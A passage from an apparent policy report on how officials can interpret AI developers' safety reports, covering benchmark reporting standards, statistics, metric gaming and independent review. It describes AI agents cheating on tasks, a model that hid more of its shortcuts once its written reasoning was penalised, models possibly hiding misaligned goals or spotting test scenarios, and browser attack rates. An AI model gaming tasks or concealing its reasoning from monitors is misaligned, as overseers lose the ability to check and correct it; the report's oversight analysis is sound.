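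*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version may have been unable to detect the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored SecureBio's advice. But anyone who relied on that report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one.

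### What two scores must have in common

Developers can use the same name for different tasks. *Evaluation Cards* traces a GPT-5 score of 99.4% "on MATH", a well-known set of mathematics problems, to the advanced questions in a 500-question selection from that set. Another company's score "on MATH" might cover the whole set.

The tested model may also differ from the one on sale. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares recent safety reports. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.7, including some that it had trained not to refuse requests. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety tests, though it described the changes. A score from a model that refuses dangerous questions mostly measures its safeguards, while a score from one that doesn't refuse measures what an attacker might get after defeating them. An official needs both scores,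 labeled to show which is which.

Elicitation is harder to standardise because more effort doesn't always produce a higher score. Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on hacking tests with extended reasoning on than with it off. Meta ran some sensitive chemistry and biology tests on Muse Spark without external tools, and treats those results as a lower limit on what the model can do.

The number of attempts can change a score more than anything else. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each problem, it will score about 20% with one attempt and about 67% with five independent attempts if any success counts. OpenAI allowed GPT-5.5 twelve attempts at one set of hacking challenges and one at another, so even two scores in the same report may not be comparable.

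Readers also need a baseline to interpret a score. Reed and colleagues supplied the human scores that Google had left out of its Gemini 2.5 Pro report, and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. The experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, which makes the model look better against them than it should. Developers also have to say which experts they are comparing the model with. For one troubleshooting test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI cites the score of an expert at the 80th percentile of a group of 12, which is a higher standard than the group's average.

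Finally, every score is uncertain. In the virus example, the model scored 74 on 100 questions. If the questions are a fair sample of the subject, chance gives a 95% margin of about nine points either way, so the model's true level could be from 65 to 83, a range that includes the threshold of 70. A cautious regulator might require safeguards whenever the top of the range reaches the threshold. A score of 61 would then trigger safeguards on a 100-question test, compared with about 67 on a 1,000-question test. This would give developers a reason to write longer tests, because a wider margin would count against them.

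A complete entry on the front page could still be short:

> The release model, with refusals removed, scored 74% (65% to 83%) on version 1 of the virus troubleshooting test, which has 100 questions. It was allowed to search and was scored on the best of five attempts. Specialists scored 70%, and the previous model scored 56% under the same conditions as the release model.

### The STREAM standard

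The most detailed attempt at a reporting standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which lists 28 items that a developer should report about its tests of a model's chemical and biological ability. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Version 1 covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and leaves out trials in which people attempt tasks with a model's help.

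| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 items) | The ability and the threat that the test concerns; which scores would rule the danger in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and who checked it. If people grade the answers: who they are, how they grade and how often they agree. If a model grades them: which model, its instructions, and whether anyone checked its grades |
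| Elicitation (3) | The exact version tested; the safeguards in place and any attempts to get round them; the prompts, tools, attempts and computing limits |
| Model performance (3) | Average or best scores; the margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | With a human baseline: who took the test, how they scored, and what time, tools and incentives they had. Without one: why not, and what to compare the score with instead |
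| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have overturned it, and whether anyone registered this beforehand; how the model might improve within months; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any disagreements |

The item on ruling a danger in or out is especially useful to non-experts because many tests can do only one. A model that fails an easy multiple-choice test on laboratory methods almost certainly can't guide someone through the real work, but a model that passes may not be able to either. An official who knows that the test can only rule danger out will ask what harder test came next instead of being alarmed by a pass.

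Graders give each item one point if it meets the full standard, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. On elicitation, for example, a developer meets the minimum by listing its methods and earns full credit by describing them in detail, including the limits on computing and, if possible, sample prompts. The information must be in the report itself, so a link to someone else's paper earns nothing. If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body and print that body's statement instead.

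A STREAM score measures how well a test is reported, not how good the test is or how safe the model is. A developer could run a weak test on a dangerous model, describe it perfectly and get full marks. Printing the total score on a report's front page would therefore be a bad idea, since many officials would take 26 out of 28 as a sign of safety. The total could also hide which two items were missing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report inadequate for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies all the criteria.

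No developer came close to that standard in spring 2025. Reed and colleagues, all of whom had helped to write STREAM, graded the biology and chemistry benchmarks in reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each benchmark, they counted how many of the applicable items the developer had met at least in part. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and Google at most 5 of 19.

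The three reports had different gaps. Google gave margins of error for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Sixteen of the 23 items were met, fully or partly, by at least one developer, so each company could improve a good deal by copying the others. No developer met the other seven. These included giving a sample question, fully describing elicitation and, most seriously, saying which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

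The study is small, and the reports predate the standard. The graders had to use judgement, although they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. They chose some of the most detailed reports of the time, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse.

The trend since then is less clear. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the GPT-5.5 card gives question counts and expert baselines for several biology tests. But the institute found no mention of biological or chemical testing for DeepSeek's V4 or Mistral's Large 3. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI companies became less transparent over the year, though the index it uses covers much more than safety tests. The best reports may be improving while the rest of the industry falls further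 behind, and a reporting standard can't do much about companies that report nothing.

### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two other proposals have nearly identical names. The earlier one, *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), reviews 68 papers on how developers report test results and proposes a short card for each model. The developer fills in the languages and types of input tested, then lists each ability with its benchmark, scoring method, prompting method and score. Safety tests and outside risk assessments each have a separate block. Developers should also name a team to answer challenges to the card and say how quickly it will respond. Neither STREAM nor the later proposal requires this in the same form.

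The researchers used public documents to try to fill in cards for three models. For OLMo 2, an open model, the only safety score they found was 80.6, an average over six sets of tests. A model could get that average by scoring about 81 on all six, or about 97 on five and almost zero on the sixth. For Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0, they found no safety scores and left the block blank. Those blanks are probably the most useful part of the format, because a reader of the original documents could easily have missed that the scores were absent.

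*Evaluation Cards*, the 2026 proposal, uses software to collect published results automatically, so developers don't have to fill anything in. The software has collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and identifies which tests are the same. It shows whether a developer has given the basic settings needed to repeat a test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources agree. In the mode for policymakers, a missing setting appears as a plain sentence: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

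The project found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairings had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the results, and developers left out settings more often than outsiders who had tested the same models. But most of these benchmarks measure general ability, and a fixed 5% threshold will sometimes flag differences that are due only to chance.

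Dhar and colleagues say that the usefulness of their card still needs testing, and the only evidence for the usefulness of *Evaluation Cards* is favourable interviews. For now, a regulator could use the three proposals for different purposes. STREAM suits the detailed part of a report that specialists will read. The short card is more like a summary page, though it lacks a field for the threshold. The automated system could warn an official when two scores with the same label aren't comparable, which she would be unlikely to discover herself.

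### Arithmetic for reading a safety report

If a developer tests a safeguard 300 times and it never fails, its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A safeguard that fails once in every 100 trials on average has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without failing (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians find the highest failure rate p consistent with n failure-free trials, at 95% confidence, by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives approximately 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

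The rule applies to the safeguards Anthropic planned for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which stopped every browser attack in 129 scenarios. Three divided by 129 is 2.3%, so about one similar scenario in 43 could still contain an attack that works. This assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try, but attackers will look for scenarios that Anthropic didn't think of.

A low rate can also add up to many failures. A model that never misbehaves in 3,000 tests could still misbehave once in 1,000 sessions. With a million sessions a day, that could mean 1,000 incidents a day. To show that there would be fewer than one a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure. Nobody is likely to run that many realistic tests, so a claim that failures are extremely rare has to rest partly on other evidence, such as monitoring after release.

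Repeated attacks have a similar effect. About 6.5% of browser attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded with its original safeguards. At that rate, ten independent attacks would have a 49% chance of succeeding at least once.

Percentages can also make a change look larger, as in the Lipitor advertisement, or smaller. The success rate of those browser attacks had been 2.0% on Mythos Preview, so all of these descriptions are true:

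- Attacks succeeded more than three times as often.
- The success rate rose by 4.5 percentage points.
- The share of attacks that the model resisted fell by less than 5%, from 98% to 93.5%.

A critic would choose the first and a developer the last. An official can avoid both by asking how many of every 1,000 attacks succeeded before and how many succeed now, which here are 20 and 65. She can then multiply each rate by the number of attacks her agency expects, to estimate roughly how many would succeed. If the agency expects none, because its assistant never opens web pages, even a threefold rise doesn't matter.

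### What "very low" means to different readers

Many of the most important conclusions in safety reports contain no numbers. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic calls a misalignment risk "very low", OpenAI treats a biological capability as "High" but below "Critical", and Meta puts a biological risk at "moderate or lower". Readers can't rank these ratings. OpenAI's describes what the model can do, while Meta's describes the risk that remains after safeguards. Meta rated the same model "high risk" without safeguards.

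People understand the same words differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings: "very likely" means at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people what numbers they took these words to mean in sentences from the panel's reports. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended, and "very unlikely" a higher one. Their answers also varied widely, partly according to their politics and their views on climate change.

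When the researchers printed the range next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", people's answers became more consistent and closer to the official meaning, whatever their politics. Budescu's team repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages, and *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) reports that numbers next to the words helped again. A table of definitions elsewhere in the document was less effective. A developer that defines "very low" in an appendix shouldn't expect many readers to apply the definition.

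The developer's choice of scale also matters. European medicine leaflets use "very rare" for side effects that affect fewer than one patient in 10,000. The climate scale uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, a limit 1,000 times higher. Either term might seem a natural translation of "very low", but few people would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe.

A regulator could require developers to put a range, an event and a period next to ratings such as "very low", for example "very low (less than 1 in 10,000 that the model causes more than 50 deaths within a year)". Nobody can calculate this probability, as developers will point out, and an invented number may carry more authority than it deserves. But "very low" already implies some estimate, and outsiders can't see from the word alone how rough that estimate is. The regulator should also accept the answer "we can't give a range",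 because an official would learn more from "very low" with that answer than from "very low" alone.

Developers could make more credible forecasts about smaller and more common events, such as a model gaining access to a system that its testers hadn't authorised it to use. A regulator could then compare the forecasts with what happened. If a developer gave each of 20 unrelated events a 10% chance, about two should happen. If those estimates were right, six or more would happen only about 1% of the time. Seeing six would therefore give the regulator good reason to distrust the developer's estimates of events too rare to check.

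### How a number improves while safety doesn't

When companies report one simple number, others can use it to rank them, as happened with driverless cars in California. The state required companies testing the cars to report disengagements, the occasions when the technology failed or the human test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists then ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu came top with 18,050 miles, while Waymo, Google's sister company, had 13,219.

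Baidu's figure had been about 200 miles the year before. Its cars may have improved, but it is hard to believe they had become nearly 90 times better. Each company had to judge whether a takeover had been necessary for safety. It could also choose where to drive, so it could improve its figure by testing on quiet roads, although it would learn less there. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that the numbers didn't show whether a car was ready for the public.

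The ranking was also statistically weak. Baidu had only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, so its true average could have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, a range that includes Waymo's figure. Waymo ranked lower, even though its result was much better evidence because it had driven more than 1.4 million miles.

Medical researchers can make a result look better by changing what they measure. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes the researchers had said in advance they would measure. On average, researchers correctly reported 76% of their main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added about five new outcomes per trial without disclosing the change. A trial that measures enough outcomes will usually produce a favourable result by chance. If a treatment does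 nothing and researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is 64%.

An additional problem for AI developers is that they can train a model on the measure itself. Google gives an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

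A regulator that tracked only the openly discussed shortcuts would have seen a large improvement, even though the model had become harder to monitor. Nobody at Google was trying to deceive anyone, and the company cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It published both figures, so readers could see the problem. But without the counts, readers can't work out whether the model took more or fewer shortcuts in total, because one figure is a relative fall and the other is a share. A regulator should also ask whether the developer used a measure, or anything close to it, in training. If so, a good score is weak evidence of good behaviour.

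### One test for every developer

Many of these problems shrink if one outside body runs the same test on every model. In early December 2026, Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
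| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An official could learn more from these five lines than from five system cards that each used the developer's own definition of cheating. The gap between the top and bottom is too wide to be an accident of scoring. Google has a model near each end, so a procurement officer who asks only which company is safest could make a serious mistake.

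Smaller differences are harder to interpret because the percentages are averages over only 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would also average 0.8%. An agency whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating 20% of the time. Running each scenario more often would measure cheating in those 25 more precisely, but wouldn't show how the model behaves in other situations. A model that never cheated in any of the 25 could still cheat in up to about 12% of other situations (3/25, by the rule of three), assuming Gray Swan's scenarios are typical.

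The cheating rate also doesn't measure how much harm the cheating could do. Once a public ranking matters to sales, developers will have a reason to train their models on scenarios like Gray Swan's. Gray Swan could keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly, but then this year's 0.8% might not mean the same as next year's.

### Choosing tests in advance when models keep improving

The obvious remedy for switched outcomes is pre-registration, in which a developer records its tests and thresholds before it sees any results. STREAM says a developer should report whether it pre-registered, either by publishing the record or by giving it to a credible outsider. It gives an invented example in which a developer tells the British and American AI institutes that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five listed results occur. The developer would then find it hard to dismiss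 a test as unimportant after a bad result.

A test that a developer chose two years ago may be useless today. Anthropic acknowledged in its report on Opus 4.7 that the latest models had reached the top scores on nearly all its tests based on hacking competitions. GPT-5.5 had done the same on OpenAI's set. A developer that had to keep using only its old tests couldn't measure how much more dangerous its new model was, and would have an excuse for not finding out. Developers also discover new dangers during testing, and a fixed list of tests shouldn't force them to ignore those.

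Pre-registration doesn't have to bind developers to their original interpretation. STREAM lets them change it afterwards if they say so openly. Reed and colleagues would go further and have developers publish only an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk, without promising to be bound by it. This is realistic while experts still disagree about what the tests mean. It also lets a developer explain away every bad result, although a regulator could see how often it did so.

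AI testing has another weakness that drug trials mostly lack. A drug company runs a large trial once, over years, but a developer can run a benchmark on dozens of versions of a model during training. By the time the developer registers a threshold of 70, it may already know that the model scores 66. It should therefore register the threshold before testing any version of the new model, and report how many times it ran each test. It could file the details confidentially and publish them after release, so that nobody can train on the questions.

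Someone also has to compare the report with the plan. Goldacre's team found problems in 58 of the 67 trials and wrote to the journals about all 58. The journals published only 23 of the letters, typically after about three months. For safety reports, the office that holds the registered plan should make the comparison itself, if possible before the developer releases the model.

When a developer does replace a test, it should run the new one on the previous model too. SecureBio did this with o1 and o3. If OpenAI had given o3 only the harder version of the virology test, its 44% would have looked like a fall from o1's 59% on the easier version, and an official might have concluded that the more capable model was safer.

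## Adversarial review and the independence of reviewers

A developer can register its tests in advance, report every score and still draw a conclusion that the scores don't support. Catching this requires adversarial review, in which reviewers try to find where a report's claims fail and publish what they find.

Developers also use outsiders in three other ways that can look like adversarial review. In the virus example, an outside tester might ask the model the 100 questions and report a score of 74. A certifier might confirm that the developer followed a set procedure, such as allowing five attempts at each question. An adviser might privately warn the developer that it stopped too early, at a score of 58, and the developer could ignore the advice. An adversarial reviewer instead starts from the claim that "risk is very low" and asks whether the scores, filters and monitoring are enough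 to support it.

METR, one of the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face breach, does several of these jobs, sometimes in the same document. Its two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in spring 2026 are probably the best public examples of adversarial review in AI.

### Sixteen answers to a survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it couldn't automate AI research, and therefore probably couldn't automate research in other dangerous fields either. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were too easy for Opus 4.6, so the claim about entry-level researchers depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

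METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, describes the access its reviewers had. Anthropic gave the small team a confidential supplement with the survey questions, details of the follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for faster AI research. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

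The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 0.1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result couldn't show that the chance was very low.

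The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title named the risk level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considers both the wording and the small sample minor problems.

Five of the 16 initially gave a worrying answer. Three thought the model would probably be able to replace a researcher within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic asked these five to clarify their answers, but not the other eleven. METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, found no sign of strong pressure. Still, rechecking only the worrying answers is unlikely to make the overall result more worrying, and it could make it less so.

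METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. This suggests that the estimates by Anthropic's staff could also be very inaccurate. But the developers overrated the AI, so the trial gives no reason to think that Anthropic's staff underrated it.

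Better survey answers wouldn't have fixed the argument, because Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. METR points out that AI could speed up research dramatically if it ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

Anthropic also miscounted an answer. It wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," but told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and Anthropic had counted the sixteenth as a no. METR called the miscount a significant issue in its original review. It dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, but it recommends reading the original.

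One answer out of sixteen is a small error, but it favoured the developer and affected the main evidence for its conclusion. METR missed the error in March, when its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* stated that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. It found the error only when it returned to the survey with more documents. Anyone with the sixteen final answers could have found it quickly.

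### Why an official needs both halves of the verdict

METR concluded that Anthropic was right about the risk but hadn't presented adequate evidence for it. METR agreed largely because of its own evaluations, and because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

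An official who hears both that METR agreed and that the evidence was inadequate can leave Opus 4.6 alone and ask for better evidence on the next model. If she hears only that METR agreed, she will assume that the method works and have no reason to object when the developer uses the same survey on a stronger model. Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR notes that neither the Risk Report nor its review applies to it. If she hears only that the evidence was inadequate, she may decide that Opus 4.6 is dangerous and spend a month on the wrong problem.

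The second half matters most for models that the public has never used. If a developer relied on a survey like Anthropic's in a confidential summary about an unreleased model, California's emergency office wouldn't have months of public experience to draw on. An official there could ask, "Which of your reasons would still hold if nobody outside the company had ever used this model?"

METR's suggested improvements would take little effort. Anthropic could add a survey option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", survey more people, use neutral wording and say how long each person had worked with the model. It could also track earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power.

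### Rating each claim

In both reviews METR breaks Anthropic's argument into claims and rates each one in three ways. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim. Adequacy of information is whether the developer explains its evidence clearly, without gaps that it could easily fill. The third rating is whether METR agrees with the claim, using evidence from any source. These are four of the 15 claims in the March review, slightly shortened:

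| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The risk is also low for the other models that the report covers | Significant issues | Not rated | Mostly agree |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
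| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |

The last two rows need to appear together. Finding no evidence of bad goals is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them, and METR isn't sure of that, partly because models can often tell when a test scenario is artificial.

METR agreed with ten of the 15 claims, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one. It found significant issues with the reasoning behind seven of the claims, but was satisfied with the information on every claim where it rated the information. These ratings let an official see in a minute or two that Anthropic was mostly open about its evidence but sometimes read too much into it.

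The format's one flaw is that the same weak argument can get a better rating if the reviewer knows from outside evidence that the conclusion is true. METR reserves its worst rating, "critical", for problems that make it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. It never used that rating in the May review, but it says it would probably have called some issues critical without the outside evidence. A fourth column could fix this by stating whether the developer's own evidence would have been enough.

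METR also reviewed what Anthropic had removed from the public version of the sabotage report. It asked how much material was missing and what kind, whether the stated reasons were justified, whether Anthropic had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic made five redactions and labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR thought one of those four contained no intellectual property, although Anthropic had accurately described it as commercially sensitive. METR accepted all five overall, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm.

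An official who can't see behind a redaction gains a lot from this, especially from the last question. But Anthropic also privately told METR things that weren't in the report, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published them. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. This and other private answers persuaded METR to downgrade an issue from significant to minor.

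Such exchanges can look like a reviewer giving in, so METR's decision to publish two versions of the March review is helpful. Six days after METR shared its first draft, Anthropic sent a revised report, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR lists all eight in an appendix, so a sceptic can judge whether each change to the report justified dropping the criticism.

### Regulators who check for themselves

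The FDA checks a company's evidence more thoroughly than METR could. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the agency data on individual patients, and the FDA's own staff reanalyse the data. The company pays the agency more than $4 million in fees for a full application but can't choose its reviewers.

A trial of the diabetes drug Avandia shows what reviewers can find in raw records. The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had reported that the drug didn't increase cardiovascular hospitalisations and deaths overall. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, went through a sample of patients' files and reported about a dozen cases in which people taking the drug seemed to have had serious heart problems that the trial hadn't counted. The FDA required an independent re-examination. In 2013 the Duke University researchers who carried it out largely confirmed the original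 result, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug. Marciniak's criticism was still worth making, because doctors had much better grounds for believing the result afterwards.

The equivalent for AI would be a regulator that receives the model's answers to each question, with the settings for each run, and rescores the answers. It could then see for itself that the model scored 58 with one attempt and 74 with several.

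The SEC uses a much cheaper form of review. By law it must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. If its staff find a passage unclear or incomplete, they send the company a comment letter, and the company must explain itself or improve the disclosure. Staff often ask about adjusted earnings. The SEC publishes the letters and the company's replies at least 20 business days after it closes the review.

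Companies seem to read each other's SEC comment letters. In *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) studied companies that hadn't received a letter about their risk-factor disclosures. These companies changed their disclosures more when the SEC had commented on those of an industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and all of them would probably read a published letter about a summary that left out the browser attacks.

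An office with few technical staff could do this kind of review, since many of the useful questions are about the text. Its weakness is that SEC staff work mostly from what the company has written. A letter might have made Anthropic explain how it counted its survey answers, but only if a reviewer had thought to ask about that.

### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Reviewers also need a reason to report what they find. The best evidence on this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

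In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran there on 473 factories with the state's pollution regulator. About half the factories kept the old system. The rest were randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

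Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied. The factories they visited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

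The researchers introduced several changes together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the random assignment, the payment or the checks. Pollution is much easier to check than AI risk, because a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney. The factories presumably cleaned up because the regulator could punish them. An honest review of an AI model might change little in California, where the emergency office cannot delay a release.

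Even so, the United States is about to adopt something close to the old Gujarat system, because the six companies that made the White House pledges are each due to hire their own external auditor by 31 December 2026. A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified reviewers, assign them at random and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into. A second team could repeat part of one in every ten reviews.

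The companies may prefer to run the fund themselves. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes talks between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body to test models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. A joint body would at least stop each company from seeking out a lenient reviewer. But if the companies also chose the body's leaders, they would still be choosing their auditor as a group.

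### Levels of assurance and Audit Cards

A procurement officer who reads that "an independent auditor reviewed this model" can't tell whether the auditor spent a year inside the company or an afternoon looking at slides. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such reviews.

At Level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and a sensible minimum for frontier AI. At Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and only at Level 4 could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them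 about something important.

METR's reviews probably belong at Level 1 on that scale. After an earlier review of an Anthropic report in 2025, METR said that it had to assume good faith for many of the company's answers, and that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game the review. An official should see that caveat, or a number that means the same thing, beside the verdict. But she might mistake "Level 1" for a grade of the model's safety, as she might with a STREAM score.

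Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties to developers and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A non-profit body would accredit auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American board oversees the accountants who audit public companies. Audit findings would expire once their assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a bigger market for audits. That is a reason to scrutinise how much auditing they recommend, though it doesn't weaken the case for disclosing who pays auditors.

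An assurance level reduces a review to one number. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a fuller record of the circumstances of a review. They list six features that a reader needs to interpret an evaluation, and ask evaluators to state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. They also scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outsiders, giving each feature 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a thorough one.

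| Feature | What a reader should learn | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope and purpose, and when the findings will go out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The methods, and how to interpret the results | 1.15 |
| Access | What the evaluators could see, with how much time and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who selected the evaluators and who paid them | 0.15 |
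| Review | Who checked the work, and how to report an error | 1.10 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports contained nothing on integrity. The other three, all from developers, earned one point each. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute all scored zero. The scores measure disclosure, not conduct, so a zero doesn't mean that anyone had paid for favorable findings, but readers had no way to check.

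METR's 2026 reviews are much better on the two weakest features. They include the dates, the confidential documents, the non-disclosure agreement and the company's rights over publication. A regulator could require every reviewer to provide the same information in half a page, and a non-expert would understand nearly all of it.

### Reviewers with no right of access

Most outside reviewers of AI models work by invitation. The strongest government team is probably the UK's AI Security Institute, which has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it relies on their goodwill. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute early access.

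The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the problem in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten critical gaps in how the UK handles AI safety. The second is the lack of legal powers to access models, and the third is the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. These gaps are closely connected, since nobody can verify much about a model they can't examine.

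The committee praises the institute but stresses that it isn't a regulator. It warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". This weakness is separate from a lack of access. METR could examine Anthropic's survey and call the evidence inadequate, but it couldn't make the company run a better one. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. Reviewers would then judge whether the evidence supports a claim, and someone with a mandate would decide how to respond.

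The government may act on some of this. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, questioned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November. According to Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the new principles the Prime Minister set out that day included many from the report. But principles don't give the institute a right of access, and the UK still has no frontier AI law.

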